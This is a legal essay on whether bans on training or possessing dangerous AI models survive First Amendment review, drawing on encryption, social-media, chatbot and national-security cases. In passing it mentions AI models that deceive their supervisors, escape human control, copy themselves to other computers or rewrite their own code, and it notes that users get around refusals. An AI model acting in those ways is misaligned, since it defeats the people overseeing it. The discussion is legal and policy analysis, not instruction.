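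Protection for the training data also does not necessarily extend to the model. Paradis asks at what point encoding speech into a model would strip it of protection, and notes that a CD is unreadable without a player. But a CD reproduces a musician's recording, whereas a model mostly produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that models abstract their data much more than ordinary compression does and do not convey discrete ideas the way a sentence does, but he thinks neither fact is relevant under current doctrine.

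His argument is also weaker now than it was in July 2024. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as fixing software and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A model that has learned to break into networks by practising gets less of that skill from a curated library of human writing. The skills that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban, including hacking and automated AI research, are the kind that developers teach this way.

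The claim that weights are only data may also fail. Weights need an inference program to run. Defense Distributed made the same point about its gun files, calling them "mere information stores" that do not execute, but Krause still found the complaint inadequate. She compared code with aeronautical charts, which contain information but which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass. Under her opinion, someone could still prove that a particular file communicates ideas, but the opinion gives little support to the argument that all information is speech.

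### Can people read weights, and does it matter?

Rozenshtein shows how unreadable weights are by comparing them with the code for a toy model. A beginner in Python could follow the code, but even an expert could learn nothing from the weights without running the model or doing sophisticated analysis.

Paradis replies that the First Amendment has never required intelligibility. Fibre-optic pulses are meaningless to the eye, and the Supreme Court protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning. He is right that encoding alone cannot disqualify something as speech. But musicians play music to affect the people who hear it, whereas someone who downloads weights wants a working model and will probably never look at the numbers.

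Interpretability research could narrow the gap between weights and code. Researchers in this field study what happens inside a trained model, often by running it on many inputs and looking for internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts. As their methods improve, people can learn more from a model's weights, which could matter under *Corley* because it protects instructions that a human can understand. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that researchers still largely did not understand how models work inside, but a legal rule based on that lack of understanding would not be very stable.

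Better interpretability tools would not answer Kerr's objection. Rozenshtein quotes Kerr's example of a new padlock. You could learn more about the lock by taking it apart than by reading a book about it, but that doesn't make the lock speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Similarly, interpretability researchers who find a dangerous skill in a model's weights have learned something about the model, but nobody sent them a message.

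The defence would be much stronger for a group that publishes a small model specifically for other scientists to examine, and can show that they do examine it. Bernstein won on evidence of this kind. Such evidence is also relevant under the Third Circuit's factors, which include the recipient and the purpose. If the same group released a powerful model to millions of people who want to use it, interpretability would be a much less convincing reason, even though the two models' files look alike.

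### Training and keeping weights, or publishing them

Unlike a person who publishes weights, a company that trains a model and keeps it on its own servers has no audience. It is mainly giving commands to computers, which the Second Circuit regards as never protected. The Sanders–Casar bill punishes people for developing and possessing banned systems, so the developers who most need a free-speech defence may be those who keep their models private.

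The obvious reply is that the First Amendment also covers the creation of speech. The government could not defend a ban on filming by pointing out that nobody had seen the film. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", though Krause dismissed that line as unnecessary to the decision. In any case, the reply works only if the finished model is speech, so defending the training run this way depends largely on Paradis's argument about weights.

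Rozenshtein allows two exceptions for publishing weights. First, taking weights away might stop people from using a model to speak, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not speech. He adds, however, that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. Second, a person might post weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it can when it enforces a neutral law against someone who breaks it to make a point.

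### A paper about a training method

A paper that explains how to train a prohibited model has a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the model itself. In all three encryption disputes, the government ended up leaving the scholarly text unrestricted, including the textbooks in Karn's and Junger's cases and the paper in Bernstein's. Nelson, the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case, cited the exemption for print as evidence that officials cared about what the software did and were not trying to suppress ideas. If Congress banned a training run but let people publish the method, the government could make the same argument.

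The training run itself is easier to classify as conduct. John Villasenor's opinion piece for Scientific American, *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, contrasts writing software for a driverless car, which can be expressive, with running it to steer through traffic, which is not. He also imagines a cap on the size of AI models. Its defenders would say it limits computation and burdens expression only incidentally. Opponents would make a separate argument based on the outputs of generative models.

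Published training code falls between a research paper and a training run. *Junger* would cover it because it is source code that engineers read and discuss, and the Third Circuit might also protect it if the author could show that people learn from it. The program in *Corley* could unlock a DVD with a few clicks, but code for training a frontier model does nothing until somebody supplies the data and an enormous amount of computing power. Publishing it therefore looks more like teaching than handing over a finished tool, though that difference will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

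Prose may also come to function like code, since AI coding agents can already turn a plain English description into a working program. Fletcher had a similar worry about computers that obey spoken commands. If usefulness to a machine were enough to remove protection, a clear methods section in a scientific paper could lose it. Krause's rule avoids this result because it excludes only purely functional code, and people read a paper to understand its method. Officials may disagree, however. The State Department kept restricting Bernstein's plain English instructions even after it had released his paper.

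## Do a model's outputs make building it protected speech?

A developer who cannot show that weights are speech can still argue that a ban on building an AI model might burden the speech the model would carry. A printing press isn't speech, but a law against building presses would almost certainly violate the First Amendment because it would stop people from printing. Many people would have an interest in how this question is answered. Barthold cites a 2025 AP-NORC poll in which 60 percent of Americans used AI to find information.

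Lawyers argue that a model's outputs make building it protected speech on behalf of both developers, who shape the model's answers, and users, who read those answers and write with the model's help. Someone who keeps a model at home could also rely on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected the private possession of obscene material at home.

### Developers as editors

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Florida law and a Texas law that limited social media companies' power to remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it decides which posts to block, how to rank the rest and which to label with a warning, even though other people wrote them. Because the lower courts had analysed the facial challenges incorrectly, the Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, but a majority joined the passage on editing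 in order to guide those courts.

Barthold extends this reasoning to an AI developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google changed it after a scandal. Barthold thinks people were angry because they understood that Google controlled the opinions behind the pictures. Elon Musk's xAI has likewise claimed that developing a model is expressive.

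Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about companies that leave moderation choices to a machine. She imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool's language model work out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had made an expressive choice in that case. Barrett did not answer the question, and she was discussing the moderation of posts, not chatbots, but judges in several later cases have relied on her concurrence.

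Barthold replies that the First Amendment has never required a human to choose every item. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in the library's books. In a 1995 case, the organisers of a Boston parade kept their First Amendment rights even though they let nearly everyone march and did not edit anyone's message. Barthold would ask only whether a human made some choice along the way and whether the end product is expressive.

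Peter Salib, one of the three law professors who wrote about AI safety laws and the First Amendment, rejects the comparison with editors in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. A video game designer can tell a personal story in software, but a chatbot's developer wants it to be able to express almost anything, including on subjects the developer has never thought about. For example, a model asked for its favourite number could give many answers, and its developer would disagree with nearly all of them. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children. He also argues that a company cannot claim the outputs as corporate speech, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

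Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reach a similar conclusion by asking about intent. The First Amendment protects a portrait because the painter meant to convey something, but it doesn't protect spilled paint. They also point out that AI companies disown their models' words. Google, for example, tells users of its office software that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. A company that disclaims its model's answers in defamation suits will have trouble claiming them as its own speech to challenge a congressional ban on the model.

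Both critiques are stronger against the claim that a developer speaks through every sentence its model produces than against the claim that it speaks through the model's general outlook. Salib is right that a developer cannot dictate a model's reply to a new question, but developers do write down the values they want a model to have and train it accordingly. For example, Anthropic published a new version of its "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. A law against particular values, like Paradis's imagined ban on a model trained on Fox News, would interfere with something that looks a lot like editing.

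*Moody* helps a developer much less against the Sanders–Casar bill, which mostly bans models with certain skills, because a company that trains a model to find security holes is not expressing an opinion about them.

### Users as readers

A user's free speech claim does not depend on who wrote the model's output. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that a model's outputs will often be its developers' speech, but put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak.

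The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information in many cases. In the 1960s, federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American who wanted a copy of *Peking Review*, sued and won in 1965 because the postcard burdened his rights as a reader. Barthold concludes that readers may likewise judge machine-generated text for themselves.

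Salib accepts part of this. He compares a model to a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have an interest in hearing. He also describes outputs as tools for producing speech, like theatres and radio waves. In his view, the government can regulate listening and tools more freely than speech itself, which would leave lawmakers "significant, but not limitless" discretion over AI safety.

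Atkinson and colleagues go further and argue that listeners have no right to hear outputs that have no speaker. A person may find the meaning of life in the shape of a rock in a park, but the city can still remove the rock. Their argument seems too strong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in support of its brief in a Florida chatbot case that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Atkinson and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by allowing courts to review, under a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, laws that stifle what people would go on to say with a model's help.

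The right to receive information may still be of little help to someone who wants a model that nobody has built yet. In 1972 the Supreme Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak, but it let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold calls the case a wash and leaves it off his list. The analogy is loose, since courts defer heavily to the government on immigration, but the case shows that a right to hear ideas does not always include a right to the source the listener prefers.

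### Users as writers

People also use models to draft essays, translate leaflets and edit films, and a law regulating the tools people use for speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by large publications because it singled out the press. In the same case, the Court accepted that newspapers must obey ordinary economic regulations.

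Atkinson and colleagues answer that nobody has a right to the best available tool. A sculptor might make a more impressive work by firing a machine gun at a block of marble, but that does not create a right to own a machine gun. The government also regulates cameras, although photographs are speech. Atkinson and colleagues argue that AI differs from cameras because a photographer knows what the camera will record, while a user cannot predict what a model will write. Barthold doubts that courts can measure human input this way, since a camera also does most of the work of making a photograph.

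The Minnesota case suggests that a court should consider whether the law singles out tools for expression. A rule that applies to every training run above a certain size would cover models of proteins and weather as well as chatbots, so it resembles an ordinary economic regulation, while a ban on chatbots alone would look more like the tax on ink.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal trial judge in Florida considered some of these arguments in 2025. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, and Google, which had licensed its technology. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds.

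Character Technologies relied mainly on its users' rights. It argued that the First Amendment protects people who receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Garcia's lawyers replied that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker, and that nobody in the case claimed to be the speaker. They called the outputs "probabilistic computations", as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports.

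On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other protected media. She asked how they were similar, and thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She found support for her doubts in Barrett's concurrence.

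Conway's ruling was narrower than Courthouse News's report that she had found the company's models "are not speech". She was deciding a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and has not yet heard evidence. She left the company free to raise the First Amendment again later.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman finds the judge's doubt that strings of words are speech baffling, because stringing words together is the definition of speech. He suggests that the real difficulty was the company's strategy. By relying on its listeners' rights, the company avoided admitting that it publishes what its chatbots write, which could hurt it in a defamation case, but it also left the judge without an identified speaker.

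Conway also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expresses. Goldman thinks this distinction fails because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. That objection is serious for a chatbot whose whole function is conversation, but less serious for a model that breaks into computers, since a court can describe a break-in without discussing any ideas.

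Judge Conway's order refusing to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* binds no other court. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls its First Amendment analysis cursory. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such an order. According to Barthold, the case had settled by March 2026 without a final decision on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

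### Models kept at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three obscene films. The government can ban the sale of obscene films, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them. It held that a state has no business telling a man alone in his own house what to read or watch.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied this rule to AI in August 2026. The government alleges that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make obscene images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) held that the First Amendment bars the possession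 charge.

The government argued for punishing possession because offenders could use the images to groom real children and the images could make abuse seem normal. It also argued that a ban might shrink the market for images of real abuse, and that AI images make it harder to prove that a child in a picture exists. Judge Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of these reasons in 2002, when it struck down an earlier ban on computer-generated images. The panel had misgivings about applying a decision from before modern image generators, but lower courts cannot overrule the Supreme Court. In a concurrence, Lee and a second judge asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law.

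Someone who keeps a prohibited model on a home computer could cite *Anderegg* against the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on possession. The argument is weak, because *Stanley* rested largely on Georgia's reason for acting, which was to protect Stanley's mind from the films. Ohio punished people for possessing images of real abuse in order to protect the children, and in 1990 the Supreme Court upheld that law even for images kept at home. A ban on a model that could escape human control or help make a nerve agent likewise protects other people. The *Stanley* opinion also left room for laws against possessing drugs and guns, and suggested that there might be compelling reasons to ban possession of documents that could injure the country.

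*Stanley* gives even less protection to a company that builds a model, because a data centre is not a home. Anderegg still faces the charges of producing and distributing images, because the trial judge refused to dismiss them and the appeal concerned only possession. The opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints, repeats an older rule that a right to possess something at home does not include a right to have someone supply it.

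### From outputs to construction

All of these arguments are easier to make for a model that already answers questions than for one a company wants to build. Atkinson and colleagues ask when in a training run the First Amendment would start to apply, since a model still produces gibberish after a few hundred training steps. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the First Amendment also protects half-written novels. The harder problem for developers is that the government may have reasons unrelated to speech for stopping them from building a model.

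The Supreme Court faced a similar mixture of speech and conduct in 1986, when New York tried to close an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there. The Court let the state proceed without any First Amendment review, even though the closure would have stopped the owners from selling books at that address, because the state was acting against the prostitution and the owners could sell books somewhere else. A government that stops a company from building a model because it could hack into power stations would presumably rely on that case and describe the loss of conversations with the model as a side effect.

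Even Barthold's position allows some rules about building models. He accepts that a state can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, as long as it does not regulate what the model tells people. He barely considers a ban on superintelligence, and in a footnote he dismisses the danger of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people as too speculative to know how to address.

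Users who lose one kind of model can usually write and do research with another. If Congress banned only systems that could overthrow the government, people would still have today's chatbots. The Sanders–Casar list of traits weakens this defence of a ban because it may also cover current products, and the more useful models a ban removes, the more it restricts what people can read and write. Barthold would also cite a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book. The Court feared that booksellers would protect themselves by stocking fewer lawful books. Developers facing 20 years in prison might similarly stay well below the legal limit.

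A ban defined by what a model tells people is much harder to defend in this way, because no other lawful model can tell them the same things. Tennessee's original bill against models that provide emotional support would have removed that kind of conversation from every chatbot trained under it. The state would in effect be regulating outputs before they are produced, and users could object even if Salib is right that the outputs are nobody's speech.

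The Sanders–Casar bill partly shares this problem. Its ban on models that deceive humans could cover a chatbot that plays a liar in a story, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting this ban to models that mislead the people supervising them. The ban on weapons uplift has a stronger justification, but in the 2002 case on computer-generated images the Supreme Court held that the government cannot ban speech merely because it might lead to a crime at some indefinite time. Prosecutors would have to show a closer connection to a crime, which should be easier for a working nerve gas recipe than for a general chemistry lesson.

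The speech arguments are weakest when a model acts on its own. An AI agent that hacks into a network or rewrites its own code produces mostly commands to computers, and often nobody reads them. Barthold concedes that agents could one day become so remote from human input that their developers' editorial rights would no longer apply. He still argues for a right to read what agents write to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But that right would not give anyone a right to have a computer carry out an agent's commands.

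## How strictly would a court review a ban on building models?

Once a court has decided whether building a model involves speech, it must choose a test, and the same evidence can satisfy one test and fail another. Salib and other defenders of AI safety laws expect a lenient test, while Paradis expects a strict one. Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions.

### If building is not speech

The most lenient standard of review comes from *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York tried to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. New York's highest court sided with the bookstore, but the Supreme Court reversed because the prostitution carried no message. Chief Justice Burger observed that nearly every legal penalty makes it harder for somebody to speak. Prison keeps a thief from speaking in public places, for example, but that does not make the law against theft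 a restriction on speech.

If a court saw a training run in the same way, it would apply rational-basis review, asking only whether Congress could reasonably think such runs dangerous. The ban would almost certainly survive.

Stricter review applies if the forbidden act is expressive, or if the law falls disproportionately on people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax on paper and ink did. Developers would compare a training ban to that tax, arguing that most of the companies that train the largest models are building systems that generate text. Justice O'Connor added in *Arcara* that a state could not use a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop whose books it disliked. A president who enforced a safety law only against a company whose chatbot criticised him would raise the same problem.

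The Supreme Court acknowledged in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that it had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a burden becomes disproportionate.

### If building is partly expressive

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had recently made it a crime to destroy a card on purpose. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that the burning was partly expressive and still upheld his conviction. A law that restricts conduct of this kind is valid if it passes four steps:

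1. The government has the constitutional power to pass the law.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The law restricts expression no more than is essential to further that interest.

The Supreme Court upheld the law against burning draft cards because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever a person meant by burning one. In a case about AI, the two sides would probably argue most about Congress's motive and the law's breadth.

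The government's reason for a law can make the *O'Brien* test inapplicable. In 1989, the Court refused to apply the test to Texas's prosecution of a man for burning an American flag, because Texas wanted to protect what the flag stands for. A ban on building models could fall outside the test for the same reason if congressional committee reports complained about chatbots' political opinions. The government can more easily meet the test's requirement that a law restrict speech no more than is "essential", because the Court has read that word loosely.

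Salib compares AI models with tools for speech and arrives at roughly the same test. He proposes an even weaker one when only listeners' rights are at stake, such as those of people who want to read a model's output. The government would then need only a genuine and legitimate reason. He draws this from *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists challenged a California rule that stopped them from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face. The Court upheld the rule because interviews had turned some inmates into disruptive celebrities, which gave officials a substantial reason for it. Prisons are a special setting, though, and judges defer to the people who run them.

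### If the law turns on content

In June 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing but let researchers have them. Vermont saw the law as regulating a commodity, but the six-justice majority in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* held that it was content-based because it singled out marketing as a subject and drug companies as speakers. The majority did not have to apply strict scrutiny, since the law failed even the milder test for advertising. If a legislature described model weights as mere data, a court would still ask whose use of the data it had restricted, and why.

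Four days later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California relied on psychologists' studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Scalia wrote that the studies showed correlation, not cause, and that one researcher had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California had not restricted cartoons, and the industry already ran a rating system that the state could have relied on instead. Scalia wrote that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

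### The Supreme Court's recent choices

The TikTok case is the most useful precedent for a law that would stop a technology company from operating. Congress gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business, or it would become illegal to distribute or update the app in the United States, where it had 170 million users. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025 under intermediate scrutiny.

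The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They called the law content-neutral because it depended on who controlled TikTok, and TikTok could not escape it by changing what its users saw. The main reason for the law, keeping Americans' personal data away from China, also had nothing to do with anyone's message. The government's other reason, that China might secretly manipulate the videos people saw, may well have been content-based. The Court did not decide that question because it found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone.

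TikTok proposed milder measures, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law despite these alternatives. It also allowed Congress to regulate one company without regulating other apps that collect data.

A limit on computing power resembles the TikTok law in an important way, since a developer cannot avoid it by changing its model's output. But the justices had only two weeks after the last briefs to write their opinions, and they warned against reading the holding broadly. They also relied on Congress's finding that China is a foreign adversary, which has no parallel when the developer is an American company. Justice Gorsuch, who voted to uphold the law, had "serious reservations" about calling it content-neutral.

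In the Texas age-check case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny partly for a practical reason. It reasoned that the test works only if it strikes down nearly every law it is applied to, so using it for online age checks would endanger the ordinary checks that shops have long carried out. Justice Kagan thought strict scrutiny clearly applied. *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (Howe, 2025) reports her argument that the law burdened adults' protected speech because of its content.

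Defenders of an AI ban will like the majority's reluctance to apply strict scrutiny to age checks, but the ruling gives them limited help. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an essay by an ACLU lawyer who represented the websites in the case, argues that the Court allowed a more lenient test only for laws that burden speech rather than ban it, and only for material harmful to minors. A law against building a model is a ban and, unlike age checks, has no long history behind it.

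In March 2026, the Supreme Court sent *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Colorado counsellor's case, back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court strongly hinted that Colorado's ban would fail. The Court also explained that a law's burden on speech counts as incidental in two situations. The first is when the speech is closely tied to a crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. The second is when the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag.

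NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, takes *Chiles* to mean that states can no longer relabel speech as conduct. That reading goes a little too far for AI, because nobody disputed that Chiles was speaking. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote in a concurrence that content-based laws that take no side in a debate raise a harder question, and that strict scrutiny may be unnecessary when there is no real danger that officials are suppressing ideas.

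### Strict review with deference

A law about AI could survive strict scrutiny. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation, and support includes training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations.

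The government defended the law as a rule about conduct and argued only that it would pass intermediate scrutiny. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the Project, recalls that all the justices agreed with his clients about which test applied. The Court still ruled against them, six to three.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court demanded more than the *O'Brien* test because the plaintiffs' guilt depended on what they told the PKK. They could share general knowledge, but teaching a specific skill was a crime. Still, the majority gave great weight to Congress's finding that any contribution to terrorist groups helps their violence, and to the executive branch's agreement. It accepted that conclusions about terrorism must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence", and reasoned that the PKK might use lessons in international law to stall and manipulate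 its opponents. According to Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court had never before upheld a restriction on political speech under strict scrutiny.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, did not think the government had shown that banning peaceful advice would reduce terrorism. The majority limited its ruling. Anyone could still praise the PKK independently, and the Court did not promise to uphold every future prosecution.

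Congress would cite this case to defend an AI ban as a national security measure. The Court deferred partly because the case involved foreign relations, so the comparison is stronger for a model that could help a foreign army or a terrorist than for one that might escape its developer.

### Are capability bans content rules in disguise?

Salib and colleagues wrote the best-known defence of AI safety laws in June 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. The bill then would have required developers to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. Salib and colleagues argued that California would be regulating weights for their function, and that courts had repeatedly allowed such rules even for source code, which is far more expressive. They expected intermediate scrutiny at most. Since the Supreme Court has accepted aims as modest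 as preventing petty crime, they thought preventing mass casualties would easily count as important enough.

They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies but does not censor them. The law could even keep a particular model off the market if its developer had no way to make it safe. But they thought a court would strike down a version in which officials rejected every certification unread or deliberately set impossible standards. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a department that never issued a charter would face the same problem.

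The comparison with fires is weaker for forbidden capabilities that consist of telling people things. A burning effigy is dangerous whatever it depicts, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is illegal because of the explanation. Developers would argue that such a ban is in effect a content-based rule, and they could cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the government also insisted that it was regulating conduct.

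Salib and colleagues answer that the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on very dangerous speech, such as speech integral to crime or speech that assists terrorists. Paradis partly agrees. He would accept laws against AI systems that produce instructions for murder-for-hire or for making illegal drugs, and he concedes that laws can sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is involved. But he objects to laws that go beyond the dangerous instructions and restrict the model itself.

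The objection is therefore serious against a ban defined by information, though it would not necessarily defeat the ban. It is very weak against a ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers.

### Three clauses, three likely results

Suppose Congress passed an act that banned training very large models without a permit, building models that give expert help in making a pathogen, and training models to offer emotional support. A court would consider each ban separately.

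#### A permit for training runs above 10^26 operations

This clause limits computation regardless of the model's output, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review or, as in the TikTok case, assume that the First Amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny. Paradis would disagree, since he thinks a limit on a language model's size is a limit on speech.

The government would claim an interest in preventing cyberattacks, mass casualties and loss of human control. To be safe, it should bring evidence that a model's abilities tend to grow with computing power, that developers cannot reliably predict them before training, and that waiting until release to regulate would be too late because someone could steal the weights or the model could cause harm inside the company.

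Challengers would propose alternatives to a ban, such as testing finished models, security rules, and liability for harm. They would also repeat Governor Newsom's complaint that small models can be dangerous. Neither point would usually defeat a law under intermediate scrutiny, since Congress may address only part of a problem. But Congress should still explain why milder rules would not work. In 2014 the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down Massachusetts's buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried measures that worked elsewhere. The Court upheld the TikTok law partly because officials had already spent years negotiating with the company.

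The clause would probably survive this stage, although the permit requirement would also have to satisfy the rules on prior restraint.

#### No model able to give expert help in making a pathogen

The choice of test is hardest for this clause. The word "expert" makes it closely resemble the law in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which banned advice based on specialised knowledge, so a court could treat the clause as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A court that thinks a model's outputs are nobody's speech would probably choose intermediate scrutiny. Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* could also support a less strict test, since a ban on help with pathogens takes no side in any public debate.

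The government's interest is compelling under any of these tests, but the parties would dispute how much the model adds to what a person can already find in a library. Good evidence would come from controlled trials in which people without training attempt laboratory tasks, some with the model and others with only the internet. If the two groups did about equally well, the government would have serious difficulty satisfying strict scrutiny.

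Challengers could name several milder measures:

- removing dangerous biology papers from the training data
- training the model to refuse dangerous requests
- giving full access only to approved scientists
- requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders
- prosecuting the people who try to make weapons

The government could answer that users get around refusals, and Salib and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no reliable method existed to stop them. Prosecution comes too late if an epidemic has begun. The point about approved scientists is harder to answer, because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge and the clause makes no exception for them.

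A court would probably uphold the clause if it applied only to models that provide substantial help beyond public sources and exempted supervised research. The outcome is uncertain for the clause as written, particularly if it covers every model with knowledge of advanced biology.

#### No model trained to offer emotional support

This clause is close to the original Tennessee bill and is the most likely to fail. It depends on the subject of a conversation, so a court would apply strict scrutiny if it thought the First Amendment covered the conversation. A challenger might even argue that the clause discriminates by viewpoint, because it would let the model tell a grieving user to pull himself together but not console him.

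The state's best argument is that a chatbot's words are not speech, as Judge Conway suspected in *Garcia*. If the court agrees, a reasonable fear of harm might be enough to justify the ban. Judges may hesitate to accept this, since even Salib and colleagues think a court should strike down a law against AI that criticises the government.

The government has a compelling interest in protecting suicidal teenagers, but probably not in protecting lonely adults from conversations they want. It would need studies showing that emotional support from models causes harm, which is much harder than showing that unhappy people use them. A survey that found more depression among frequent users would resemble the evidence California relied on when it lost *Brown*. Challengers would suggest age checks, reminders that the user is talking to a machine, automatic referral to a crisis line, and lawsuits over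 particular deaths, any of which would leave the conversations legal for adults.

A narrower rule to protect children would have a better chance of surviving, especially if it required age checks or crisis referrals. It could still fail, because *Brown* confirmed that children have free-speech rights too.

### When experts disagree about the danger

The case for the broadest bans rests on predictions that a future AI system could destroy or disempower humanity. Some researchers think such a disaster is likely, while others, such as Barthold, dismiss the danger as speculative. The Constitution lets a legislature act before everyone agrees, but how much doubt is permissible depends on which test the court applies.

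Rational-basis review requires almost no evidence. Intermediate scrutiny requires more, and the best guide to how much is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast channels, predicting that many stations would otherwise fail. Economists disagreed. In 1994 the Supreme Court found too little evidence in the record and sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months gathering more. In 1997 the Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, without deciding whose forecast was right.

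In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at a harm that had not yet happened. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, but the Court found Congress's fear reasonable because China had spent years collecting data on Americans by other means. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, which criticises bills on deepfakes and election advertising, argues that the Court has never allowed a broad technological ban that stifles protected speech just because the technology could be misused. The TikTok ruling weakens that argument, although the justices called the law a conditional ban and the threat came from a specific adversary with a record of collecting Americans' data.

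Under strict scrutiny, expert disagreement would matter much more, because the government bears the risk of uncertainty. California lost in *Brown* because it relied on studies that other research disputed, whereas the government won in *Humanitarian Law Project* by relying on informed judgement. Some of that difference comes from the subject, since judges know little about terrorism and defer to officials who see intelligence. Judges know just as little about AI, but so far they have deferred because of national security, not because a subject is technical. The two terrorist groups in *Humanitarian Law Project* had also already killed people, so Congress had to predict only how they would use further help.

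A defender of the ban could argue that a small chance of human extinction justifies more restriction than a large chance of a minor harm. The lead opinion in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, reasoned this way about speech. It weighed the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". Later decisions largely abandoned that approach for political advocacy and required an imminent danger. Lawyers would not want to rely on *Dennis* alone, but they could use its reasoning under intermediate scrutiny, where the size of a threat counts towards the importance of the government's interest.

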